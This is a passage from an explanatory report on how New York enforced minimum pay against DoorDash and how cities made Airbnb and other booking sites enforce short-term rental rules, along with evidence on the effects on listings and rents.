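The City Council closed that gap with laws that took effect on January 26, 2026. They require apps to offer customers a tipping option at checkout and extend the minimum rate to couriers for grocery apps such as Instacart. Uber and DoorDash sued over the tipping rules, and DCWP's lawyers argued the case in mid-January, according to the agency's *Advocacy Remarks Motoclick*. By the end of the month, its commissioner, Samuel Levine, had announced that the city had defeated the industry's attempts to stop both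 the tipping rules and the minimum pay law, according to *Advocacy Remarks Delivery App Settlements*.

### From 13 complaints to 152 million payments

The DoorDash case began before there was a minimum rate to enforce. In August 2023 the local news site The City reported on 13 complaints from couriers who said DoorDash had failed to pay them nearly $22,000, mostly for work in April and May of that year. Workers Justice Project, an organisation that supports couriers, had helped to bring the complaints and was handling more than 50 others worth another $55,500. DCWP confirmed that it was investigating late or missing pay for any DoorDash courier, including those who had not complained.

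DoorDash paid the first $22,000 that December, according to WageIndicator's *Doordash paid $22K to NYC delivery workers who claimed they were stiffed* (2023), but the complaints continued. In Documented's *Over 90 Delivery Workers Claim DoorDash Stole Their Wages*, a company spokesperson attributed many of them to human error, such as couriers entering the wrong bank or identity details. By April 2025, workers said DoorDash had resolved only a third of their claims. One of them, Daniel Montiel, said the company had deactivated his account and owed him $3,841 for days he worked in March, according to Documented's *Workers Say DoorDash Has Resolved Only 1/3 of Wage Theft Claims* (2025).

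Couriers can see when pay never arrives, as in complaints like Montiel's, but they are much less likely to notice that software has left some waiting time out of a company-wide calculation. DCWP found the omission by examining billions of DoorDash pay records, covering more than 152 million payments and 110 million working hours, according to Giacomazzo in *DoorDash to Pay $131.5M*. DoorDash had raised its hourly rate when the rule took effect in December 2023, but had excluded some trip and on-call time from the hours it multiplied by that rate.

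Suppose a group of couriers logs 100 hours, 60 on trips and 40 on call. At today's rate of $22.13 an hour, the company owes them at least $2,213. If the software leaves out 10 of the on-call hours, the company pays $1,991.70 and still appears to be paying the full rate. The agency can find the missing $221.30 only by checking the hours.

The investigation started under Mayor Eric Adams. Ligia Guallpa, who directs Workers Justice Project, said it "really accelerated" after Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026 (Wuthmann, 2026, *DoorDash to pay $131.5 million to delivery workers, admitting it ‘screwed up’*). More than three years passed between the first complaints and the settlement.

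### Who gets what

DoorDash agreed on September 22, 2026 to pay $131,521,414.52. The city's headline figures were more than $115 million for more than 260,000 workers and more than $16 million in penalties and costs. Aljets (2026), in *DoorDash agrees to $131.52 million New York City delivery worker settlement*, gives the full breakdown:

| Recipient or purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Couriers | $115,481,460.10 |
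| Civil penalties to the city | $11,271,686.42 |
| Nonprofit organisations | $4,300,000.00 |
| Administration of the settlement | $468,268.00 |

The settlement covers late and missing pay from April 22, 2022, and breaches of the minimum rate from December 4, 2023, both up to June 28, 2026. A second payment will cover work from then to November 29, 2026. This suggests the old calculation was still underpaying couriers while the parties finished the deal.

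For missing or late pay, the city set compensation at about 200 percent of the amount involved, plus any wages still owed. NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers* (2026) gives the example of a courier who earned $1,000 and never received it, and who now gets $3,000. A courier who received the $1,000 late gets $2,000. For minimum-rate violations, the payment depends on how many days the courier worked and how much DoorDash underpaid them.

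Couriers do not have to file a claim, because the agency identified them from the company's records. This matters because many of those due a payment have probably stopped delivering. The city now has roughly 80,000 delivery workers, less than a third of the number due a payment.

The average payment to couriers is about $440, but DoorDash puts the median at around $48. Mamdani said that about 27,000 people would get more than $1,000, and about 4,000 of those more than $5,000. By these figures, the tenth of couriers with the largest payments will receive at least $43 million, or 37 percent of the money. The settlement is large mainly because DoorDash had so many couriers and a minority of them had lost a lot.

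### DoorDash's account

DoorDash apologised, saying "we screwed up", and called the mistakes unintentional. It blamed technical bugs and complicated orders, such as deliveries that crossed the city boundary, had several stops or were cancelled, according to AP's *DoorDash to pay $131M for underpaying delivery workers in New York City* (2026). The company said the problems affected less than 1 percent of its payments in the city, according to KYMA's *DoorDash reaches over $131 million settlement with NYC workers* (2026). By its count, the average missing payment was $7.70, and 65 percent of the people affected were underpaid by $1 or less.

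Those figures describe the smaller part of the case. According to BKReader's *‘We Screwed Up’*, DoorDash attributed $12.3 million to missing or late pay and $83 million to what the article calls a question of how to calculate bonuses. Novaknown's *DoorDash Counted the Delivery, Not All the Work. NYC Sent the Bill* (2026) attributes the $83 million to the online-time calculation, which fits the city's findings better. The two sums total $95.3 million, about $20 million less than the city's total for workers, and neither side has publicly explained the difference. By DoorDash's numbers, the kind of violation couriers complained about accounts for only about an eighth of the $95.3 million, and the agency found the rest in the data.

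Bugs could explain a missing payment on a cancelled order, but they are a weaker explanation for leaving out whole categories of time, and DoorDash doesn't blame bugs for those omissions. The company still disputes the city's method of counting time between deliveries, though it has agreed to use it. Because DoorDash settled, no court has decided which method the rule requires.

Terri Gerstein, who enforced labour law for New York State for nearly two decades, is less forgiving in TPM's *What's Missing From Coverage of the Massive DoorDash Worker Settlement*. Gerstein argues that a company able to deliver a customised burrito in half an hour could have calculated pay correctly if it had cared to, especially since it knew the city was watching. This is a good argument that DoorDash could have avoided the errors, but it doesn't establish that anyone at the company meant to underpay, and the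 settlement didn't require proof of intent.

### Checking the software from the courier's side

For the next three years, DoorDash must send DCWP its pay data every month. It must also change its software so that the app cannot offer a courier a delivery in New York without recording the time as on-call or trip time. The second requirement is unusual because it addresses the cause of the underpayment in the software instead of penalising the result.

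The city still relies on monthly reports from the company it is checking, and these will probably omit any hours the company's software never logs. DCWP is therefore working with Workers Justice Project and the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, a group at Princeton University, to build software that will let couriers send their DoorDash trip and earnings data straight to the agency. If a courier's phone shows 40 hours online and DoorDash reports 34, the agency can ask about the difference.

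Like the screenshots that Bloomberg's reporters collected from Uber and Lyft drivers, the data will come from volunteers, so it cannot show how much the whole workforce has lost. A few well-documented mismatches may still be enough to expose a fault that affects everyone, and the company's full records can then show the extent of the fault. A more serious weakness is that couriers whose accounts DoorDash has closed, including several of the original complainants, may no longer be able to retrieve their data.

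DCWP's new Research and Analytics Division is leading the project. It did much of the work on the DoorDash investigation, and the agency was still hiring data scientists for the division when *NYC Announces Historic $115M DoorDash Settlement for 260,000 Delivery Workers* (2026) appeared at the end of September. Sam Krinsky, who heads the division, plans to use the same kind of analysis in other wage cases, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*. The courier software was still in development in September, so there are no results to judge it by yet.

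### The $725 million and the $104 million

When it announced the settlement, the mayor's office also said the administration had secured $725 million in increased wages and more than $104 million in additional tips for delivery workers since January. It did not say what baseline it used for these increases.

The $725 million wage figure cannot come from this year's increase in the minimum rate, which was 69 cents an hour. At that rate, $725 million would require about 1.05 billion hours of work, or more than 500 hours a week for each of 80,000 couriers between April and the announcement.

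The $725 million gain is more likely measured against pay before the rule existed. DCWP's earlier research put couriers' pay at $7.09 an hour before tips, about $15 below the present minimum. At $15 an hour, a gain of $725 million would require about 48 million hours of work, or about 16 hours a week for each of 80,000 couriers since the start of January. That is plausible, since it would mean about two deliveries an hour, given the 2.64 million weekly deliveries that The Nation reported. But if so, most of the money comes from a rule that took effect in December 2023, two years before Mamdani became mayor. The clearest new part is the rule's extension to grocery couriers in January.

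The tips figure is easier to attribute to 2026. The city first announced it in July, and if it covers the five or six months after the new checkout rule, it works out to $17 million to $21 million a month. DCWP estimated the earlier loss at $550 million over about 25 months, or nearly $22 million a month. The figures are consistent with the rule having restored most of the lost tips, but both come from the same agency and probably rest on similar assumptions.

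Neither claim comes with figures for orders, prices or hours. If the city multiplied the increase in hourly pay by the hours couriers now work, its total ignores any hours they lost when apps restricted logins. Comparing each app's total payroll before and after the rule would account for those hours. Customers also paid the extra tips and higher fees, and in Seattle total deliveries fell after a similar increase. The $725 million is therefore better evidence of how much more the apps pay for an hour of work than of how much more a typical courier takes home.

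## How did cities get Airbnb and other booking sites to enforce rental rules?

One investigation could cover DoorDash's underpayments to 260,000 couriers because the company held all the records. But thousands of separate hosts ran New York's illegal short-term rentals, and for years the city pursued them one address at a time, which a tenant organiser described to the news site Hell Gate as "basically whack-a-mole." Between 2017 and 2021 the city received 11,934 complaints about such rentals and issued about 15,000 violations, according to the site's *NYC's Airbnb Law Has Thinned Out Listings*.

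As many as 18,000 homes in New York City were being used as illegal short-term rentals by 2018, according to the city Office of Special Enforcement's *New Report Reveals Number of New Yorkers Registered to Host*. The city received about 2,400 complaints a year, so even if each had concerned a different home, it would have heard about fewer than one in seven of the homes annually. A fine did not remove the listing, because no law required the site to take it down.

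Inspectors also struggled to find the flats. An Airbnb listing omits the host's full name and the exact address, which the guest learns only after booking, as Judge Paul Engelmayer (2019) explained in *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of N.Y.* OSE could subpoena Airbnb for records about a particular building, but it had done so only 10 times by late 2018. Airbnb objected to many of these subpoenas, so OSE had to go to court or negotiate. In *Tilted platforms*, Boeing, Besbris and colleagues (2021) cite researchers who argue that, without help from Airbnb or a private data firm, cities cannot feasibly learn who the hosts are, where they operate and how much they let.

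Registering hosts was not enough to stop illegal rentals. San Francisco legalised limited short-term rentals and began registering hosts in February 2015. Fortune (2016) reported that a year later Airbnb had 7,046 hosts in the city, but the city had received only 1,647 registration applications. The city's budget analyst found that 1,055 homes, about a quarter of the entire-home listings, exceeded the 90-night annual limit on rentals without the host present. Visitors occupied these homes for an average of 200 nights. The city's planning department later acknowledged that enforcement against individual properties had done little to reduce the number of illegal rentals.

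### Making the site pay for illegal bookings

In 2016 San Francisco changed its law so that a site faced a fine of up to $1,000 for each illegal booking it handled for a fee. A site with thousands of listings could not count on escaping detection, as a host with one flat might.

Airbnb and HomeAway, a rival rental site, sued that June. In November a federal judge rejected their three main arguments, and in May 2017 they settled. San Francisco then had 2,100 registered hosts, while Airbnb alone had more than 8,000 listings in the city, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *Deal protects homes, clears way for city enforcement* (2017).

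Under the settlement, the sites had to require a registration number, or proof of a pending application, from new hosts within 120 days and from all hosts within 240 days. They also had to send the city a monthly list of their listings. When the city told them a registration was invalid, they had to cancel future stays at the property and deactivate the listing. In return, hosts could apply for registration through the sites, which made it easier for the companies to keep those hosts.

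Airbnb's San Francisco listings dropped from 8,740 in August 2017 to 4,191 in January 2018, the month of the final deadline, and listings across the main sites fell by 55 percent, according to an analysis that the Marina Times reported. CBS News reported that FlipKey, a smaller site, went from 555 listings to around 57. The settlement is the most likely cause, because listings fell at the deadline after two and a half years in which registration alone had achieved little, though the analysis had no comparison city. Some of the deleted listings were probably dormant, so illegal stays may have fallen less than listings did.

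One weakness of the settlement was that hosts could keep renting while the city considered their applications. In the autumn of 2019 more than 1,000 applications were pending, compared with 2,450 approved certificates. The city was rejecting about 30 percent of applications because the host did not appear to live in the home for the required 275 nights a year. San Francisco Planning estimated that pending applications allowed a few hundred homes to operate as tourist flats. It also warned that changing the law to stop this might lead to another legal fight.

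### Why federal law did not protect the sites

The sites' main legal defence was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of information someone else provides. The sites argued that cities therefore could not punish them over hosts' listings. A federal appeals court considered that argument in a case from Santa Monica, California.

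Santa Monica's first ordinance, in 2015, banned sites from "advertising" or "facilitating" unlicensed rentals. The city rewrote it in January 2017, after the San Francisco ruling. The new version dropped the advertising ban and instead banned sites from completing bookings for properties that weren't on the city's registry. Violations carried a fine of up to $500, up to six months in prison, or both.

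Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's opinion in *HomeAway.com v. City of Santa Monica* (2019) upheld the ordinance. The sites argued that they could not obey it without monitoring hosts' listings, which is a publisher's job. Nguyen replied that a site only had to check incoming booking requests, which are "distinct, internal, and nonpublic", against the city's list. The test was whether the duty necessarily required a company to monitor other people's content, not whether the duty would have arisen without that content.

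The sites also argued that the ordinance would in practice force them to delete listings, since nobody would run a website "chock-full of un-bookable listings." The court accepted that they would probably delete them but held that this was their own business decision, because they could obey the ordinance without changing any listing. It also rejected their free-speech claim, because processing a booking is conduct rather than speech. The ordinance did not apply to Craigslist, which advertised the same properties but did not take bookings.

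In *Ninth Circuit Chunks Another Section 230 Ruling*, law professor Goldman (2019) saw nothing new in the outcome after the San Francisco case but criticised the opinion's "overexpansive language". The court's distinction between banning bookings and ordering sites to delete listings is thin, because both can leave a website looking much the same. But under the sites' reading of Section 230, a company could escape most local housing, tax and employment rules by operating online. The appeals court reaffirmed its decision that August, according to the City of Santa Monica's *Santa Monica Home-Sharing Law Stands After Challenge by Airbnb, Inc* (2019).

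The ruling gave other cities a workable model of regulating the payment rather than the advertisement. But such a rule doesn't cover sites that only carry advertisements and let hosts and guests arrange payment themselves.

### Getting the data

A booking site's records can also help a city find illegal rentals, and the best evidence of how much they help comes from Chicago. Its ordinance of June 2016 required hosts to register, limited the number of short-term rentals in each building and added a 4 percent tax on bookings. Owners could add their buildings to a list of those where short-term rentals were forbidden. Platforms needed a city licence and had to share data, but the city did not start receiving Airbnb's data until March 2017.

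Jin, Wagman and Zhong (2024), in *The Effects of Short-Term Rental Regulation*, used that nine-month gap to separate the effect of passing the law from the effect of being able to check who was obeying it. They counted the Airbnb listings open or booked in each postal area every month from January 2016 to May 2018, then compared the change in Chicago with the change in Atlanta, Boston and Los Angeles, which did not yet have citywide rules.

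Passing the ordinance had no detectable effect on the total number of listings. Once the data feeds began, the number fell by 16.9 percent, leaving it 16.4 percent below where it would have been without the ordinance. New listings fell by 26.4 percent, compared with 11.6 percent for listings that had existed since January 2016.

The researchers also followed hosts who were already active before the ordinance, counting anyone with three or more properties as professional. Individual hosts began withdrawing their listings as soon as the ordinance passed. Professional hosts did so only after Airbnb started sharing data, and some instead raised their minimum stay above 31 days, which took their listings outside the ordinance. Jin and colleagues suggest that professionals had more knowledge and resources to avoid the rules until the city could see what they were doing. By May 2018, the probability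 that a listing was active had fallen by 14 percent for professional hosts and 18 percent for individuals.

Jin and colleagues concede that their method cannot fully rule out that the ordinance would have taken effect slowly even without the data. However, Chicago's total began to fall only in February 2017, just before the feeds started, while the other three cities kept growing. The timing of the professional hosts' response is harder to explain without the feeds. Four cities are also a small sample for judging statistical significance, so the estimates are probably less precise than they appear.

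Chicago still allowed hosts to operate while their registrations were pending, as San Francisco did. In December 2020 only 53.2 percent of its Airbnb listings were registered, and another 34.4 percent were pending. The city closed the loophole in June 2021, and by September 2023 the registered share had reached 74.7 percent.

The ordinance also reduced the value of Airbnb bookings in Chicago, by 30.5 percent for professional hosts and 22 percent for individuals, relative to the other cities. Jin and colleagues estimate that this lowered the city's revenue from short-term rental taxes by 9.5 percent, despite the higher tax rate. Hotels had no detectable gain. Burglaries fell near buildings on the prohibited list, but theft, robbery and assault did not.

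New York tried to get similar data through Local Law 146 of 2018. Every month, each booking site would have had to give OSE the address of every short-term rental in the city, along with the host's name and contact details, the number of nights booked and the money paid. Airbnb and HomeAway sued. In January 2019, a month before the law was due to take effect, Judge Engelmayer blocked it while the case continued.

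The ruling rested on the Fourth Amendment, which protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches. Engelmayer held that a company's records about its customers are its own property and that an order to hand them over counts as a search. In a 2015 case about hotel guest registers in Los Angeles, the Supreme Court had required that a business get a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. New York's law offered no such chance before the fines began. Under the city's first reading of the penalty clause, Engelmayer calculated that Airbnb could have owed more than $1 billion for 2016.

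He also objected to how much data the law demanded. It would have covered all of the more than 700,000 New York bookings Airbnb handled in 2016, whether or not the city suspected the hosts of wrongdoing. By the same logic, he wrote, a city could collect every patient's medical records to look for billing fraud. The city argued that the data would make enforcement much easier, but it had sent the two companies only 15 subpoenas, and Engelmayer saw little evidence that subpoenas were inadequate. The city could equally have sent so few because subpoenas were laborious. Each covered one building and Airbnb contested many of them, so OSE could hardly have used them to investigate thousands of homes.

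San Francisco avoided this problem because the sites agreed in a settlement to provide data. Santa Monica's ordinance also demanded data, but the trial court interpreted it as covering only requests that complied with the Fourth Amendment, so the sites did not pursue the issue on appeal.

New York reached its own settlement with Airbnb in 2020, under which Airbnb dropped its lawsuit and the Council was to pass a narrower law. According to the New York City Office of the Mayor's *City of New York and Airbnb Reach Settlement Agreement*, sites would report quarterly, and only on listings that were booked for at least five nights in the quarter and offered either an entire home or space for three or more guests. Renting out an entire home or hosting three or more guests usually makes a short-term rental illegal in New York. The city gave up information about people renting a spare room to one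 or two guests but kept nearly all the details it had wanted about everyone else. The reporting began in January 2021.

This made illegal hosts easier to find, but the reports covered stays that had already happened, and OSE still had to pursue each host separately.

### Checking before the guest pays

Local Law 18 moved the check from after the payment to before it. Suppose the Brooklyn host with the spare room wants to let it for a weekend in May for $400. The host must first apply to the Mayor's Office of Special Enforcement (OSE) and pay a non-refundable $145 fee. The host must live in the home and, if a tenant, certify that the lease allows hosting. OSE's final rules also require one document to prove identity, two more to prove residence, such as a utility bill and a bank statement, and the web address of every existing listing for the home.

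OSE then checks that the building has no uncorrected violations that would endanger guests and isn't on the city's list of buildings where short-term rentals are forbidden. That list works much like Chicago's and covered more than 21,000 buildings by 2025. OSE also tells the building's owner about the application. OSE cannot register rent-regulated flats or public housing. Successful applicants get a registration number valid for up to four years.

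The host adds the number to the Airbnb listing. Before Airbnb can take a fee, its software must send that number to OSE's verification system, along with the host's name, the address and the listing's web address or identifier. Under New York City Council's *Local Law 18* (2022), the system checks whether the registration is current and whether the other details match the city's records. If everything matches, the system issues a confirmation number and Airbnb can charge for the weekend.

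If any detail doesn't match, Airbnb is not allowed to take its fee, and the booking should stop. A host who uses a neighbour's registration number fails the check because the address is wrong. A host who has registered a spare room and uses that number to advertise a second flat fails for the same reason, and also because the new listing's web address is not on file.

Airbnb must repeat this check once a year, and when a registration expires or the host's details change, but not for every guest. OSE first proposed quarterly checks but relaxed this after comments from the companies and the public. Each month the site must also send OSE the listing's web address and the confirmation number for every short-term rental transaction, and certify that it made the checks. The report doesn't have to include names or payment details, because hosts have already given the city their own information.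 That probably makes it easier to defend than the reports Engelmayer blocked.

The fines for a single booking are modest. If Airbnb took a $60 fee for that $400 weekend without a valid check, the city could fine it up to $1,500, or up to $180 if Airbnb could prove the size of its fee. An unregistered host could owe up to $1,200, because the maximum is the lesser of $5,000 and three times the rental income. But a site that ignored the system could owe $18 million for 100,000 unverified bookings, even at $180 each. Each booking left out of the monthly report can bring a larger fine, up to $1,500 or all the fees the site earned from that listing in the past year, whichever is greater.

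Under the law's timetable, the penalties should have applied from May 2023. OSE held two public hearings on its rules and opened registration in March 2023. Airbnb then sued the city, calling the rules a "de facto ban". A judge dismissed the case in August 2023, according to Skift's *NYC Enforcement Boss on Short-Term Rental Law* (2025), and the city began enforcing verification on September 5. Airbnb's description fits hosts who let entire flats, but older housing laws already banned most of those rentals, and Local Law 18 made that ban much harder to ignore.

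OSE first worked with the booking sites to make sure they were using the system correctly, and within four months Airbnb's listings for stays of under 30 days had fallen by about four-fifths. Hosts who wanted to follow the law had to wait, because New York, unlike San Francisco, does not let people rent while an application is pending. Hell Gate reported that by February 2024 OSE had received 5,661 applications and approved 1,387, and that nearly two-thirds of all applications were still in the queue or on hold. By then, OSE was starting work on applications after three days, down from three months.

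The system can confirm who registered a home, but inspectors still have to find out whether the host is there. In early 2024, Airbnb still had more than 300 registered listings for entire homes outside the hotel-type buildings where such listings are legal, according to figures Hell Gate obtained from Inside Airbnb, a project that tracks listings. Another 265 listings had changed from entire homes to "private" or "shared" rooms.

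OSE now has far fewer places to check. In the year to June 2026, it revoked registrations for the first time, cancelling 17, and had another 15 cases pending. All involved false statements in applications. Companies rather than individuals received 67 percent of its summonses. Christian Klossner, who runs OSE, says the law has shrunk illegal renting to a size that "can be handled with direct enforcement". Direct enforcement failed between 2017 and 2021, but it is more realistic now that most illegal bookings are gone from the main sites. OSE has also pursued at least one smaller service, Kiki Club, and announced a $152,000 settlement with it.

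### The European Union's version

The European Union's short-term rental regulation leaves the limits on renting to national and local authorities. It gives authorities that run a register of rentals a right to the platforms' data, so European cities do not need to bargain for it as San Francisco and New York did.

The European Union's random checks of registration numbers are weaker than New York's system, which checks every listing before the site takes a fee. Registration is also easier to get. A host receives a number automatically after submitting a declaration, and officials examine the declaration afterwards. If they find a problem, they can suspend the number and order platforms to remove the listing. This spares honest hosts New York's long wait, but it lets a host with a false declaration operate until someone checks, much as hosts with pending applications could in San Francisco.

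It is too early to say how well the regulation works. It has applied only since May, and the Chicago study needed more than a year of data from after the feeds began in order to measure their effect. For now, the regulation's reach depends on how quickly authorities begin examining declarations and set up registers, because platforms have no numbers to check in areas without a register.

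## What did short-term rental rules do to listings, rents and hotel prices?

Booking sites have had to refuse unregistered short-term rentals in New York since September 2023. Listings fell almost immediately, by about 80 to 92 percent according to published estimates, which differ mostly because they use different starting counts.

### How far listings fell

Declines varied more widely among individual neighbourhoods. In the first month, listings fell by 70 percent in Tribeca but only 23 percent in nearby Battery Park City, according to The Broadsheet's *Prevalence of Short-Term Rentals in Lower Manhattan Drops*. The 92 percent figure comes from Airbnb's *New report finds NYC's short-term rental law takes toll on outer boroughs* and excludes Manhattan. The city's baselines are higher still. The NYC Office of Special Enforcement's *New Report Sheds Fresh Light on How Local Law 18* (2025)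 compared 3,000 registrations with more than 38,000 listings on a single site in early 2023.

The counts from the data firm AirDNA appear in Bisnow's *NYC Has Issued $16.3M In Fines* and Lung's *Airbnb asks NYC to roll back short-term rental law* (2024). Another count comes from Datastream's *What did Banning Airbnbs in NYC Accomplish?*, a 2026 analysis in an online newsletter.

| Count | Before | After | Fall |
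|---|---|---|---|
| AirDNA, short-term listings (Bisnow) | 22,000 | 3,000 (October 2023) | 86% |
| AirDNA, short-term listings (Lung) | 22,000 | 3,700 (August 2024) | 83% |
| Datastream, short-term Airbnb listings | 13,000 | 1,600 (2026) | 88% |
| Airbnb, outside Manhattan | 17,000 | 1,400 | 92% |
| NYC Office of Special Enforcement, listings on one site against registrations | 38,000 | 3,000 (2025) | 92% |

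AirDNA's citywide figures are the most reliable, because the firm counted short-term listings before and after Local Law 18. The city compares listings with registrations, but a registration is permission to host, not a listing. The city's figure of 38,000 probably also includes listings for stays of 30 days or more, which the law does not cover. In *Three years after Local Law 18 launch, registered short-term rental hosts* (2026), Karp cites an Inside Airbnb estimate of nearly 40,000 Airbnb listings of all kinds in 2022.

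Listing counts can overstate the number of homes involved, because one flat can appear on several sites or several times on one. OSE estimated that the city had 60,000 illegal listings in 2018, 43,000 of them on Airbnb, Hell Gate reported. It estimated that at most 18,000 homes were involved that year. The office's claim that the fall in listings protected "tens of thousands" of homes therefore goes beyond its own estimate.

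Many hosts stayed on Airbnb by raising their minimum stay to 30 nights, which exempted them from the law. Datastream traced the banned listings to January 2024 and found that 42 percent had done this. Another 44 percent had left Airbnb, 7 percent had switched to letting a private room, and 7 percent still took short stays, some of them legally in hotel-type buildings. If the starting figure was 13,000, about 5,500 homes moved to monthly stays. This explains why BiggerPockets, a website for property investors, reported that Airbnb's total listings in the city had fallen by only 14 percent.

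### Registered hosts and illegal ones

By the end of June 2026 the city had 3,522 registered hosts, including more than 460 approved in the previous year. According to the Mayor's Office of Special Enforcement, 76 percent of hosts own the home they registered, and 68 percent of the homes are in one- or two-family houses. The office has turned down 618 applications for rent-regulated flats since registration began.

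Some hosts still break the rules after registering. OSE said that about 20 percent of registered listings had gone back to illegal activity, such as renting out the whole home, and it warned about 500 hosts. Rental Scale-Up's *1 in 4 Approved NYC Airbnbs Now Operates Illegally* (2026) reports that OSE's estimate had risen to 27 percent by spring 2026. OSE revoked 17 registrations in the year to June, a small fraction of the listings it estimated were operating illegally.

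New York City issued just over 1,900 summonses for illegal short-term rentals in 2025, City Limits reported. That is fewer than the roughly 3,000 violations a year it issued between 2017 and 2021, but there are now far fewer illegal rentals left to find. Two-thirds of the 2025 summonses went to companies that owned the properties. This is only weak evidence that the city is targeting commercial operators rather than homeowners, because small landlords often hold a single building through a company.

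### Where the $16.3 million came from

Planetizen (2024) and other outlets reported that the city had collected $16.3 million in settlements under Local Law 18. Bisnow, the original source, later corrected its story. The figure was the total from 25 lawsuits filed since 2012. None of it can have come from Local Law 18 penalties, because OSE first sued for those in 2025.

The cases that the city publicised in those years concern older conduct and rest on older laws:

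- Rose King, who had used more than 30 Airbnb accounts to let flats in three buildings, settled for $516,000 in 2021, according to an announcement on the New York State Senate website.
- Two Brooklyn landlords accepted a $2.25 million settlement and gave up a building over illegal evictions and four years of unlawful rentals, the NYC Mayor's Office (2022) announced.
- Daniel Ohebshalom's settlement of more than $1.1 million covered tenant harassment as well as illegal rentals, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Announces City Has Won More Than $4 Million From Lawsuits* (2023). He reached it seven weeks after the city began enforcing Local Law 18.
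- Hank Freid paid $1.1 million to end a case over illegal hotels that had lasted a decade, according to the NYC Mayor's Office.
- CorpHousing Group, later renamed LuxUrban Hotels, paid $1.2 million in 2024 for more than 4,300 stays between 2019 and 2022.

The CorpHousing case owes more to the data law that followed the city's 2020 settlement with Airbnb than to Local Law 18. Inspectors responding to complaints found the first violations, and the booking sites' reports then showed that the company was using 67 flats in 29 buildings, according to *Mayor's Office of Special Enforcement Announces $1.2 Million Settlement in Lawsuit*. New York State imposed an $845,000 fine on the property firm Mega Home for rentals between 2019 and 2022, though news reports have also linked that fine to Local Law 18.

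Local Law 18 has produced much smaller sums. Its clearest result in the public record is a $152,000 settlement with Kiki Club, an invitation-only site that had arranged nearly 400 bookings without checking them. The New York City Office of Special Enforcement set the penalty at three times the fees Kiki had collected. The law works by stopping a booking before anyone pays, so small sums don't mean it has failed. But it cannot stop a host who leaves the main sites. One landlord built his own booking website after the main sites rejected his listings, according to the office's *New York City Files Multi-Million-Dollar Lawsuit to Hold Landlord Accountable*, and the city is suing him over nine flats in two rent-stabilised buildings.

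### Did rents fall in New York?

Rents in New York kept rising after the law took effect, but they might have risen faster without it, so a citywide average can't show whether the law failed. Airbnb often cites the increase as proof that it did, and puts it at 8.1 percent since 2023 in *Two years later, momentum grows to reform NYC's short-term rental rules*.

Economists usually estimate the effects of these rules with difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in places a rule affected strongly with the change over the same period in places it affected little or not at all. If the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, the difference between their changes is the effect of the rule.

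Datastream used this method to compare neighbourhoods that had many whole-home Airbnb listings before the law with neighbourhoods in the same borough that had few. It took asking rents for 80 postal areas from Zillow and 90 neighbourhoods from StreetEasy, two property websites, and accounted for new construction. It estimated that the law saved the typical renter about $52 a year, with a confidence interval from a $71 loss to a $175 saving. The data are consistent with no effect, and the largest saving in that range is less than $15 a month.

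This is one author's analysis, and no journal has reviewed it. It could also miss a real effect for two reasons. First, it compares neighbourhoods, so it cannot detect an effect they share. Someone who cannot find a flat in Midtown will look in Queens, so extra homes in one area can hold down rents across the city. Second, it uses the rents landlords ask for, which may differ from what tenants agree to pay.

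The analysis is less convincing on raw rent growth. Six of the ten neighbourhoods where rents rose fastest had many Airbnbs, and rents in Midtown rose 14.6 percent against a citywide median of 11.1 percent. But hosts put flats on Airbnb in areas popular with visitors, which may also attract tenants. In the ten neighbourhoods with the most Airbnbs for their size, rents rose 10.4 percent, slightly less than the median.

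A large effect is also unlikely because few homes were involved. The 13,000 listings made up about 0.59 percent of the city's rental homes. New York completes about 28,000 homes a year, so even if every listing had become an ordinary rental, the city would have gained less than six months' worth of construction. The 44 percent of listings that left Airbnb amount to about 5,700 homes, equal to two and a half months of construction or 0.26 percent of the rental stock.

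Some of those homes never reached the long-term rental market. In southeast Queens, where short-term rentals were especially dense, many were spare floors in owner-occupied houses near JFK airport. BiggerPockets reported that about 95 percent of the members of one homeowners' group did not plan to take long-term tenants.

The city can reasonably argue that new tenants compete for vacant flats, not the whole stock. About 31,000 of its 2.2 million rentals are vacant, or 1.4 percent, so 5,700 extra homes would have noticeably increased the number available if they had all come up at once. But that increase would have happened only once, and there is no clear sign of it in the rent data.

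### Why Berlin and Irvine got different results

Studies of two other cities found larger effects. Duso, Michelsen and colleagues (2021), in *Airbnb and Rental Markets*, examined two reforms in Berlin. From May 2016 the city banned short-term rentals without a permit, and from August 2018 it required hosts to show a registration number in their listings. For each reform, the economists studied about 20,000 rental advertisements from a seven-month window around the start date and counted the whole homes on Airbnb within 250 metres of every advertised flat.

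The first reform removed about 4,000 homes that had been available to tourists for more than 180 days a year. They were equal to 0.2 percent of Berlin's housing, but 37 percent of the number of homes built there in 2016. Duso and colleagues estimate that each such listing near a flat raised its asking rent by 16.5 cents per square metre, or 1.8 percent, and took 0.6 long-term rentals off the market. After the reform, the average advertised flat had about 1.4 fewer of these listings nearby, which implies that the asking rent on a 70-square-metre flat was about €16 a month lower than it would otherwise have been.

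The second reform mostly removed listings for homes that their hosts let only occasionally. For each whole-home listing removed, the effect on rents was about half as large as in 2016, and the researchers found no significant effect on the number of long-term rentals. Banning a summer let does not free a home if the host lives there for the rest of the year.

Irvine, California, banned short-term rentals in residential areas in April 2018 but did little to enforce the ban until 2019, when it hired a company to find illegal listings. Seiler, Siebert and Yang, in *Airbnb or Not Airbnb?*, compared Irvine with six neighbouring cities from August 2018 to March 2021. Airbnb listings fell by 23.1 percent relative to the neighbours, and the rents in signed leases fell by 2.7 percent, or $101 a month. The number of long-term rentals increased. Rents fell more for homes with more bedrooms and in areas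 that had had more Airbnbs.

In Irvine, the effect was clear in signed rents but minor in asking rents. Seiler and colleagues argue that landlords are slow to lower an advertised price and concede more in the final lease. If New York landlords do the same, the $52 estimate is too low. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Duso and colleagues found their effect in asking rents. The Irvine result may also be too high, because the study period includes the first year of the pandemic, which could have affected rents in a university city differently from those nearby.

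The type of home probably matters more. Berlin's first reform targeted full-time tourist flats, whose owners could easily rent to ordinary tenants instead. New York's law covered those flats too, but it also stopped people from letting floors of their own houses, and many owners of tourist flats could keep taking visitors by requiring stays of at least 30 nights. Berlin's effect may not have lasted either, since the number of listings recovered after both reforms. Seiler and colleagues cite another study that found no effect on rents in Berlin, Munich and Hamburg, and they attribute some of the mixed results to weak enforcement.

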